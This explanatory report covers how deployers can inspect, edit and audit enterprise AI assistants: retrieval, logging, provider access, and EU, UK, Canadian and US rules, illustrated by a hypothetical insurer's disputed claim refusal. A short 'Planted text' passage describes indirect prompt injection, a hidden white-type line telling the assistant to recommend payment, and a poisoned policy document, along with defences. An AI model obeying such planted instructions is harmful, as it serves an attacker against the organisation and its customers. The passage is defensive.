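# How organisations can inspect, edit and audit the AI systems they deploy

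## The parts of an enterprise AI system and who can see each

An enterprise AI system is software that uses a generative AI model to answer questions, draft documents or carry out tasks for an organisation, usually working from the organisation's own files. The model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them, in most current models) set during training. Around the model is more ordinary software, such as a document store, a search function and a log. Few organisations train a model themselves. Most get one from a provider, the company that builds or hosts the model or sells the finished product. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, therefore controls some of the parts and has to trust the provider about others.

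The division causes trouble when somebody disputes an answer. For example, a hypothetical insurer uses an assistant to draft claim letters from 12,000 stored documents, including policy wordings and guidance for claims handlers. On 1 February the insurer amended an exclusion clause, which lists losses the policy does not cover. A letter dated 3 March refused a customer's claim, and the customer is contesting the decision. The insurer wants to know whether the assistant based the draft on the old wording, the new wording or something else. How much it can find out depends on which parts of the system it can open and what somebody kept from that day.

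### From a question to an answer

A claims handler opens the customer's file and asks the assistant for a draft reply. Before sending the request to the model, the application adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before anything the user types. The insurer's system prompt might set the tone of letters and require every refusal to cite a clause number.

The application also searches the document store. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and 12,000 documents would normally be far too much, so the software has already cut each document into chunks, passages short enough to search and retrieve separately. It compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent passages) to find a handful of chunks close in meaning to the request, then puts them in the input with the handler's words. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or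 RAG. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* uses the term "grounding" for tying a response to such material, which can be work emails, chats and files, public web pages, or whatever the user attaches.

The search can return different results depending on who is asking. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, reaches only the data that the signed-in user has permission to open, according to Microsoft's description of its architecture. Two handlers with different permissions can therefore type the same request and get drafts that use different documents. If a manager at the insurer repeats the request in April, the manager's permissions apply, so the test may not reproduce what the handler got.

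Some assistants also have a memory, made up of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later ones. If the handler told the assistant last autumn to follow the phrasing of a particular refusal letter, that instruction could still be shaping drafts in March without anyone retyping it.

The model then turns all of this text into output. Sometimes the output is a request to use a tool, for example to look up the policy's start date in the claims database. The application runs the lookup, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This may happen several times before the model produces a finished draft.

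Filters check both inputs and outputs. Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI describes two safety systems. One surrounds the model and screens for harmful inputs and outputs. The other is in the application and inspects the assembled input and the exchanges with plugins and data sources. A log records some of what happened, though its place in the sequence varies. For Copilot Chat, the general chat version of the product, Microsoft lists logging before the last safety checks and the return of the reply. If the steps run in that order, the log could contain a response that the user never received.

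The old exclusion clause could have got into the insurer's letter at almost any of these points. A superseded policy document may still be in the store. The system prompt may still quote the clause because nobody updated it. The software may have split the amended document so that the new wording and its effective date fell in different chunks. Or the model may have received the right chunk and produced a draft that departed from it. These faults can all produce the same letter, but each needs a different repair.

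### Inspecting, editing and auditing

Inspecting a part of the system means looking at it, such as by opening a policy document, reading the system prompt or checking which filters are on. Editing a part means changing it so that the system uses the new version in later answers. Inspectability is how fully someone can look at the parts of a system, and it differs from part to part. For example, a deployer may be able to see all of its documents but none of the model's weights.

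Auditing means checking, from evidence, what a system did and whether it met a stated standard. Auditability is how far someone can do this, and it depends on records made at the time as well as access today. The insurer could read its entire store in April and still be unable to audit the letter of 3 March, because the store may have changed in between. Editing can destroy evidence. If somebody typed the new exclusion over the old one on 1 February and kept no copy, the store is now correct, but nobody can compare the disputed letter with the old wording to see whether the draft copied it.

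An auditor can still check some things without access to the model. With dated copies of the clause and the letters sent since 1 February, an auditor can count how many letters cite the superseded wording. The auditor needs these records and a standard (letters must cite the clause that applies to the claim), but does not need to know how the model works.

Documents, prompts and logs are readable data, meaning that a person can open and understand them. Interpretability is how far a person can understand why a model produces its outputs. A person can read every document in the store and still not know why the draft followed one of them and not another. Suppose the input on 3 March contained both versions of the exclusion, and the draft followed the old one. The model produced that draft through arithmetic on billions of weights, none of which is labelled with a clause it relates to. Perhaps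 the old wording came earlier in the input or resembled text from the model's training, but rereading the two chunks will not show whether either was the reason.

Readable data still narrows the question. If the record shows that the old exclusion was the only one in the input, the insurer has a fault in its store or its search, and can probably repair it without knowing much about the model.

### Three arrangements

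How much of the system a deployer can inspect depends a good deal on how it obtained the model. Cloud companies divide their services by how much the customer runs, and Microsoft does the same for AI. Its three layers are the AI platform (the model and the infrastructure under it), the application that uses the platform, and people's use of the application. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for securing it. The scheme does not set out what a customer can read, but responsibility and access tend to go together, since a company that builds the application has its code and prompts.

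**A packaged assistant** is a finished product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The provider runs the model and the application. Microsoft says the customer still manages how people use the service and secures the data that goes in and comes out. The insurer would control its documents, its staff's permissions and some of the product's settings. It would not normally see the provider's system prompt or the rules for splitting documents into passages and ranking them.

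The insurer could still consult Copilot's audit records, which, according to Microsoft's documentation, name the files the product opened for a request and can give the name and version of the model. The text of prompts and responses is stored in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, explains that an administrator can retrieve this text through eDiscovery, a tool for finding and preserving records for legal purposes. Memories are stored among the user's contacts, and legal holds do not cover them. If the insurer placed a hold on the handler's mailbox when the customer complained, the hold would preserve the prompts, but the handler could still delete a memory that had influenced the draft. Deleting the conversation would leave any memory drawn from it in place.

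**With a hosted model and the deployer's own retrieval**, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers and offers the model through a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. The deployer writes the application that chooses the chunks, adds the system prompt and sends everything to the model, so it can save a word-for-word copy of everything it sends and receives. The deployer has only black-box access to the model itself, meaning it can only send inputs and see outputs.

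The provider also decides when the model changes. Many providers let customers specify a dated version, but they eventually retire old versions. An insurer that reruns the March request a year later may find the March model gone. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this forum on AI in finance discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice.

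**An open-weight model run in-house** is one whose weights the deployer has downloaded and runs on machines it controls. No outside company can change or withdraw the model, and the deployer can keep the exact copy that drafted a letter for as long as it likes. It can also alter the weights by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes organisations at this end of the range as selecting a foundation model, which is large and general-purpose, and training it on their own data. The deployer also has white-box access, which means it can examine the model's weights and internal activity. Some methods of studying a model require this access.

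Developers of open-weight models often publish little of the original training data. If the insurer downloads such a model, it will have every weight but may have no way to look up which texts shaped them. Anyone with the weights can read the numbers, but would learn little from them about how the model handles exclusion clauses.

The entries below show who can usually read, edit and log each part, though the details depend on contracts and settings. The entries for a packaged assistant are based on Microsoft 365 Copilot where its documentation covers the point.

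| Part | Packaged assistant | Hosted model, deployer's own retrieval | Open-weight model run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider reads, edits and logs its own text; deployer reads and edits only the instructions it adds | Deployer reads, edits and logs; provider may apply further instructions out of the deployer's sight | Deployer reads, edits and logs |
| Document store | Deployer reads and edits; the product logs which files it opened | Deployer reads, edits and logs | Deployer reads, edits and logs |
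| Retrieved chunks | Provider controls cutting and ranking; deployer reads file names in the audit log, without the passages | Deployer reads and logs each chunk and edits the rules for cutting and ranking | Deployer reads and logs each chunk and edits the rules for cutting and ranking |
| Model | Provider alone reads and edits the weights; the log can give the model's name and version | Provider alone reads the weights; deployer picks a version, logs its name and can sometimes order fine-tuning | Deployer reads the weights, edits them by fine-tuning and logs which copy it ran |
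| Tools | Deployer switches plugins on or off; the product logs which were on | Deployer reads, edits and logs its own tools; provider controls any built-in ones | Deployer reads, edits and logs |
| Stored memory | Deployer can find and delete items; legal holds do not preserve them | Deployer reads, edits and logs any memory it builds | Deployer reads, edits and logs any memory it builds |
| Filters | Provider reads and edits the rules; deployer reads some warnings in the log | Provider runs its own, sometimes with adjustable settings; deployer can add and log others | Deployer reads, edits and logs |
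| Log | The product writes it; deployer reads what the product exposes | Deployer decides what to record; provider may keep a separate log | Deployer decides what to record and holds the record |

The row on retrieved chunks probably matters most for the insurer's dispute. With a packaged assistant, the insurer might learn that the product opened the policy wording on 3 March. The properties Microsoft lists for an opened file include its name, location and identifier, but not the passage used or the file's version. The insurer could compare the time of the request with the document's edit history, which would be decent evidence of the version used, though a search index can lag behind the files it covers. With its own retrieval software, the insurer could have saved the retrieved chunk and read it later.

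With a hosted or in-house system, the deployer can record these things, but a deployer that never wrote the logging code may have less evidence than a Copilot customer, whose product logs by default. Many organisations use a mixture of systems. Microsoft keeps separate kinds of audit record for its own Copilots, for other AI applications that a customer has registered, and for outside applications that staff use. It charges extra for audit logs of non-Microsoft applications and keeps them for 180 days, so a record of 3 March would lapse at the end of August, which is a short time for an insurance dispute.

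Microsoft advises organisations to start with packaged products, move to a hosted model if those do not meet the need, and build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science, security, privacy and ethics. Packaged products, it says, demand the least responsibility and skill from the customer. That reason is reasonable, but Microsoft also sells packaged products and so benefits from the advice. A deployer that follows it gives up much of the access in the table's other two columns. That loss may matter more to a firm that uses AI to draft refusals of insurance claims than to one that uses it to summarise meetings.

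### What UK financial firms know about the AI they buy

Recent figures on how firms handle this trade come from one regulated sector, finance in the United Kingdom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. They published it on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 completed the full set of questions. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and retailers, hospitals or public bodies might answer differently.

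Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms classed as highly material, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53%. These are shares of systems, not firms, so a few large users weigh heavily in them. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total. Highly material systems made up only about 7% of all reported systems, down from 16% in 2024, although their number grew.

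The regulators have warned that changes in respondents and scope limit direct comparison over time. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The rise from 35% to 53% is large enough that firms are probably relying more on outside suppliers for important systems, but the exact size of the change is uncertain.

In Wraight's account, 77% of firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed internally, but only 24% claimed it of third-party systems, for which 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so if they are shares of the same respondents, some firms that claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems also relied on vendor assurance and contracts.

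"Deep knowledge" here is a firm's own assessment, and it differs from interpretability. A bank may know the design, data and code of an internal system thoroughly but be unable to explain why the model inside it produced a given sentence. This distinction matters more now that the technology has changed. Foundation models made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in DIGIT's report two years later. The two categories overlap heavily but do not match exactly. A hosted model with the deployer's own retrieval is also hard to classify as either internal or third-party, since the deployer wrote the application and bought the model.

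For 34% of respondents, limited transparency into third-party systems was a major constraint on adopting them, second to worries about information security and operational resilience at 40%. Wraight reports that 54% of respondents also had trouble after purchase, when applying model risk management (the checks that financial firms make on the models behind their decisions) to models from vendors. According to DIGIT, 94% of firms that answered the full survey had AI policies or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

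## What a deployer may be required to show

Almost every firm that answered the full UK survey had an AI policy, but a regulator or an unhappy customer will usually want more than a policy. Depending on the rule, a deployer may have to produce a record of what happened, an explanation of a decision, a test result, or proof that a person reviewed the output. Having one of these does not supply the others, so the insurer could hold a complete log of 3 March and still owe the customer an explanation.

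The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains duties of all four kinds, but nearly all of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. If the insurer sells to customers in the EU, it first has to work out whether its drafting assistant counts as high-risk.

### Is the insurer's assistant high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its insurance entry, as reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Home, motor and travel insurance do not appear. Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026), a post on an insurance blog, interprets the entry the same way for motor and property insurance. If the disputed policy is home insurance, the assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, and the Act's duties on logging, instructions, oversight and explanation do not apply to it.

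It is harder to tell whether the Annex III entry on risk assessment and pricing covers a system that a health insurer uses to refuse claims. Risk assessment and pricing normally come before the contract, when the insurer decides whether to offer cover and at what premium. Refusing a claim comes later, so on a plain reading the entry does not cover it, though this reading is not certain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on this entry, but they were still a draft in mid-August, according to Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Another entry covers systems used by or for public authorities to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, including healthcare. A company that runs a public health scheme could fall under that entry for the same kind of refusal letter.

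According to *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. Software that writes up a refusal after the handler has decided might qualify for this exception, but software whose draft in effect proposes the refusal would have a weaker case. The exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals, according to *High risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it.

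### What the AI Act requires, and from when

If the assistant did count as high-risk, its duties would start later than originally planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start of the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26, so none of those four articles binds anyone yet.

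Article 12 will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives three purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so a log could serve all three purposes and still leave out the passage that the model received before drafting a particular letter. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

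Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. The instructions must include accuracy figures from testing and, where relevant, a description of how to collect, store and interpret the logs. They must also describe any capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explainability techniques to these parts of the article. However, several of them apply only "where applicable", so a provider whose product has no such capability could say so and do nothing more.

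The European Commission's page *Article 26* gives the official text of deployers' duties. Deployers must follow the system's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must tell people when a listed system makes or assists with decisions about them. They must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Financial institutions that comply with the governance rules in EU financial services law are treated as meeting the monitoring duty, and they keep the logs in the documentation they already maintain under that law.

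A deployer needs more than a reviewer's job title to prove human review. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the reviewer's name and authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It adds that companies with retention policies often cannot show that the policies cover the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

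The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a right to an explanation to a person affected by a deployer's decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the decision, as long as it was based on the system's output.

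Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the 2026 amendments did not postpone, so it has applied since the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. People have formally had the right it grants for four months, but it is doubtful that anyone can use it yet. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. The amended Article 111(2) also limits the Act's application to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, covering them only if their design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exempts every such system now in use from Article 86 until December 2027 at the earliest. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the lawmakers' explanation of it concentrates on providers and certification.

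The same grace period could exempt an assistant installed today from the logging and oversight duties for years. The deployer would need to show that the design had not changed, which may be difficult if the provider has since replaced the model. Article 4 already requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy among their staff, and Article 50 has required certain disclosures, including labels on deepfakes, since 2 August. Neither article gives the insurer's customer a record of how a refusal came about.

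### Explaining an automated decision under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and does not depend on the high-risk list. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions if a contract requires it, the person consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

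*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 in the EU Court of Justice, settled much of what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to have the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor, along with a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could verify them.

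The EU court instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the processing does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that, for a score like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The information given to CK suggested that she was creditworthy, and the court said that if the actual profiling had produced a different result, the company had to explain the difference.

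A scoring company can change one input to its formula and read off the new score. An insurer using a generative model can change a fact in the claim and run the request again, but the model may word its draft differently each time even when the input stays the same. Asking the model for its reasons is easier, but its answer may not reflect what produced the draft. The judgment concerned a credit score, and how "actually applied" will work for generative AI is still unsettled.

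The court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A supplier therefore cannot withhold information from the authority or a court merely by labelling it confidential, although the customer may see less than they do.

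The right to this explanation mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, widened that category. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The insurer's refusal probably falls outside Article 22 if a handler reads the claim, checks the clause and makes up their own mind, but probably not if the handler approves 200 drafts a day without reading them. In either case, the customer can ask for a copy of their personal data, which may well include what the logged prompts and drafts contain about them, though the exclusion clause itself is not personal data.

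### Supervisors in the UK, Canada and the United States

UK courts are not bound by EU rulings made after the country left the EU's legal system. The FCA's expectations are a more immediate concern for a UK insurer. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement from supervision, industry engagement and the regulator's testing schemes. These examples help a firm anticipate criticism, but the binding duties are in the FCA's rules. Under its Consumer Duty, firms must monitor the outcomes their retail customers get and be able to show evidence of them. Its insurance rules require firms to handle claims fairly and forbid them to reject claims unreasonably, whether a person or an AI system drafted the letter.

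Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, OSFI, has a guideline on model risk management, E-23, that takes effect on 1 May 2027. It expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, document it, have it independently reviewed and monitor it in use. Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had under a year to prove how their AI makes decisions. That overstates what this kind of evidence can show, because a validation report can establish that a model performs acceptably across many cases but not why a particular application was refused.

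In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to specific reasons. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the duty is narrower than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It also doesn't cover insurance claims. The banking agencies' separate 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, called for documentation, validation and independent challenge. Because agencies can withdraw guidance far more easily than Congress can repeal a statute, a bank should check whether SR 11-7 and the commentary still stand in that form before building an audit around them.

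The table separates the four kinds of evidence. "Human review" means review of individual decisions unless the entry states otherwise.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Record | Explanation | Test result | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III | Automatic logs; provider keeps those it controls for six months or more | No | No | No |
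| AI Act, Article 13 | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III | Instructions on using the logs | Help for the deployer in interpreting output | Provider's accuracy figures | Instructions on oversight |
| AI Act, Article 26 | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III | Deployer keeps logs it controls for six months or more | Notice that AI is in use | No, but deployer must monitor | Competent human oversight |
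| AI Act, Article 86 | Since 2 August 2026 on paper; practical effect doubtful | No | To the affected person | No | No |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force | Copy of the person's data | For solely automated decisions | No | On request, for many solely automated decisions |
| FCA Consumer Duty and claims rules | In force | Evidence of customer outcomes | Communications that customers can understand | Testing of some communications | No general rule for AI |
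| OSFI Guideline E-23 | From 1 May 2027 | Inventory and model documentation | General account of the model | Validation and monitoring | Review of the model |
| US credit refusals | Statute in force; check commentary | Applications and notices | Specific reasons | No | No |
| US bank model risk (SR 11-7) | Check with the agencies | Model documentation | General account of the model | Validation and monitoring | Independent challenge to the model |

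### Does the responsible party have the evidence?

Ana Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do it. A decision may pass through the deployer, a software supplier, a cloud company and a model developer, each holding part of the evidence. They write that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the settings that shaped a particular result. The UK survey gives this some support, since most firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for third-party systems.

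If the provider of a packaged assistant keeps the retrieved passages on its own servers and never gives an insurer access to them, the insurer does not break the AI Act's logging rules by not having them. However, Article 86 of the Act has no matching exception for a deployer that cannot get the evidence.

Deployers have rights to information, but the strongest are not yet available. Article 13 will entitle them to instructions. Article 25(4) will require suppliers of models and components to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider of a high-risk system, with fines for breaches. A deployer can benefit from this if the Act also treats it as a provider. The insurer would normally count as one if it built its own high-risk application on a hosted model and put it into service under its own name, but not if it bought a packaged assistant. Both articles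 start in December 2027 for Annex III systems. If Article 86 does apply today, deployers have a duty to explain 16 months before they gain the rights that would help them meet it.

Deployers already have two other rights. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data on a deployer's behalf must help it answer people's requests and must allow audits of its compliance. These rights help with general questions about a model and with personal data, but they do not oblige a supplier to keep the exact passages and model version used to produce one letter in March. A deployer that wants those kept must ask for this in the contract.

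*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* fits the argument less well than it may seem, because CK sought her explanation from the scoring company, which had the formula and the data. The obstacle was secrecy. Data protection authorities can also demand information directly from a company's suppliers, so an authority may be able to obtain information that a deployer cannot.

Jankov and Piernot are probably right about packaged products, but they are less convincing about a deployer that runs its own retrieval, because it can log the prompt, the chunks and the model version itself. Few of these rules require a deployer to know why the model followed one clause and not another. Under Article 86, a health insurer could state that the assistant drafted the letter from named policy documents, that a handler checked it, and that the refusal is based on a particular exclusion. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation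 under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. A customer who knows which clause and facts the insurer relied on can do that without an explanation of the model's weights.

If the policy is home insurance, the customer cannot use Article 86, and probably cannot use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR if the handler made a real decision. The insurer still has to defend the refusal. In English law, for example, an insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that it applies. To do so, it needs the wording that governed the policy on the date of the loss and evidence of what happened. If the letter used the wrong wording, the insurer can reconsider the claim under the right wording without waiting to find out why the assistant made the mistake. It will need the logs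 to find the other customers who received letters based on the same clause.

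## Reading and editing the documents and instructions a system uses

To learn which wording the assistant used, the insurer has to trace the clause through the software that prepares documents for search. Suppose the clause originally excluded water damage in homes left empty for more than 30 days, and the amendment raised the limit to 60 days for losses from 1 February onward. The customer's home had been empty for 45 days when a pipe burst on 10 February, so only the old wording supports a refusal.

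### From file to search result

The software first extracts the text from each file. A person can compare this text with the original, which is worth doing for scans, tables and tracked changes. With tracked changes, for example, a deleted "30" can end up next to the new "60".

Next, the system cuts the text into chunks. Policy Central, a tool that looks for conflicts in police policies (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, *Policy Central*, 2026), cut one US department's 84 or so documents into 19,737 chunks of about 600 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chunks are ordinary text, so anyone with access can check whether a clause still has its heading, exceptions and effective date. Cutting by length alone can separate a clause from these, so many engineers repeat the document's title, version and dates at the top of every chunk.

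An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in Policy Central. A person can open the list but can't tell from it what the clause says. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) notes that researchers have reconstructed text from embeddings, so the list still needs protecting.

When a handler asks a question, the software embeds the question in the same way and looks for the chunks whose lists point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

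$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only direction counts. In a toy case with two numbers per list, the question is (1, 0), the old clause is (0.9, 0.44) and the new clause is (0.8, 0.6). The old clause scores 0.9 / 1.002, or about 0.90. The new clause scores 0.8 / 1, or 0.80. The outdated clause ranks first, so if the application passes on only the top chunk, the model never receives the amendment.

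The formula does not include dates, and in real systems two versions of a clause often score almost the same. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses an example much like the insurer's, a policy amended from 30 days to 60, to show that similarity alone is not enough to distinguish the versions. It also cites results for *VersionRAG* (2025), a search method that keeps track of versions. VersionRAG answered 90% of questions about changing documents correctly, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

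An amendment issued as a separate notice can rank much lower in the search results, because it may share few words with the question. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), an engineer asks whether a software vulnerability is still unpatched. The search finds the announcement of the vulnerability but ranks the note announcing the fix 420th out of 2,300 documents. A one-page endorsement that reads "in clause 4, replace thirty with sixty" could be missed for the same reason, so the insurer would be safer storing the full amended clause.

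A person can read the scores and the ranking but cannot tell from them which words in the old clause account for its extra 0.10. The last readable stage is the assembled input, if somebody saved it.

### Checking the store

**Superseded versions.** The insurer cannot delete the old wording, because it still governs losses from January. Each version needs a start date, an end date and a pointer to its replacement. Software can help find versions that lack these, but similarity scores by themselves are a poor guide. In tests in *GVD* (2026), cosine similarity alone achieved an F1 score of 0.56 at distinguishing duplicates, refinements and contradictions. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Adding a model that checks whether one passage implies or contradicts another raised the score to 0.90, and a further step raised it to 0.94.

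Results like these may not carry over to insurance, because contract amendments can look nothing like the agreement they modify. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) used AI models to check whether cited internet standards were still current. Replacement standards often repeat the title of the document they replace, and one model rarely caught a replacement whose title had changed.

**Contradictions.** Baker and colleagues built 302 test pairs from the police department's policies, including 26 pairs of rules that nobody could follow at the same time. Their more thorough method recognised 88.5% of these conflicts when given both sections, and 61.5% when it had to find the pair itself. Another method, which makes fewer comparisons by checking each chunk only against its nearest neighbours, caught an estimated 42%. For example, one rule barred narcotics officers from wearing uniform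 off duty and another required uniform on extra-duty jobs, but they shared so little wording that neither chunk was among the other's 20 nearest neighbours.

The sample is small and the company that runs the tool did the testing, but the drop in performance from judging a pair to finding it is large enough to take seriously. The cheap scan covered nearly the whole library in five minutes for $13. At that price, the insurer could reasonably run one after every revision, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that the store is consistent.

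Reading the store won't show what is missing from it. The insurer needs to compare the store against an outside list, such as every product on sale and the wording each one uses. It should also ask the assistant questions that the store cannot answer. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested chatbots on life-insurance contracts. In one scenario, ChatGPT marked nearly every contract as covering the event, while Gemini marked most as denying it, often based on a generic product description. A handler could easily assume that either answer came from the contract's wording.

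**Access permissions.** An index holds a copy of a file's text, and that copy does not always keep the original file's permissions. One test is to put a harmless document containing an invented word in a folder that only managers can open, then ask the assistant about that word from a handler's account. Permissions can also be too tight. If handlers can't open the folder with the new wording, the assistant may draft from the old wording, and no error message will appear.

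**Planted text.** Claims files contain letters, invoices and emails that outsiders wrote, and one of these could include a line in white type instructing the assistant to recommend payment. The application puts this line into the same input as the insurer's instructions, and models do not reliably distinguish between the two. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker with access to the document store could also add a false policy document, worded to rank highly for a particular question.

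The insurer can limit who may add policy documents, keep customers' files in a separate store, and compare the extracted text with the visible page to find hidden lines. Searching for suspicious phrases catches crude attacks, but an attacker can always reword the text.

### What a clean sample proves

Few organisations will read 12,000 documents closely, so most will check a sample. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 documents chosen at random and finds no faults. If a share *p* of the store were faulty, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty documents is about 1%. The store could therefore still contain about 120 faulty documents. To lower the bound to ten, the reviewer would have to read roughly 3,100 documents.

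A random sample is also a bad way to look for one particular fault. A sample of 300 of the 12,000 documents has a 2.5% chance of including the one file with the old exclusion. Contradictions are even harder to find, because each involves two documents, and 12,000 documents make about 72 million pairs. A reviewer who sees only the 30-day clause could find it clear and correctly formatted, and pass it. For a known change, the insurer should search for every document that mentions unoccupied homes and read all of them. Random sampling is more useful for estimating the general condition of the store.

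### Following an edit through the system

When somebody at the insurer saves the new wording on 1 February, the assistant's answers do not change yet, because it searches the index, not the file. In Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, customers must sync the index each time they add, change or remove files, according to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*. The sync extracts the text of changed documents, splits it and embeds it again, and removes deleted documents from the index. New entries can take a few more minutes to appear in searches.

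AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (2026) describes daily, weekly and monthly schedules, and gives policy documents as an example for weekly syncing. On a weekly schedule, the insurer could send letters based on the old limit for up to a week. But even a monthly sync would have run between 1 February and 3 March. If the index had only the old clause on the day of the disputed letter, a sync probably failed or the new wording was in a file that the sync did not cover.

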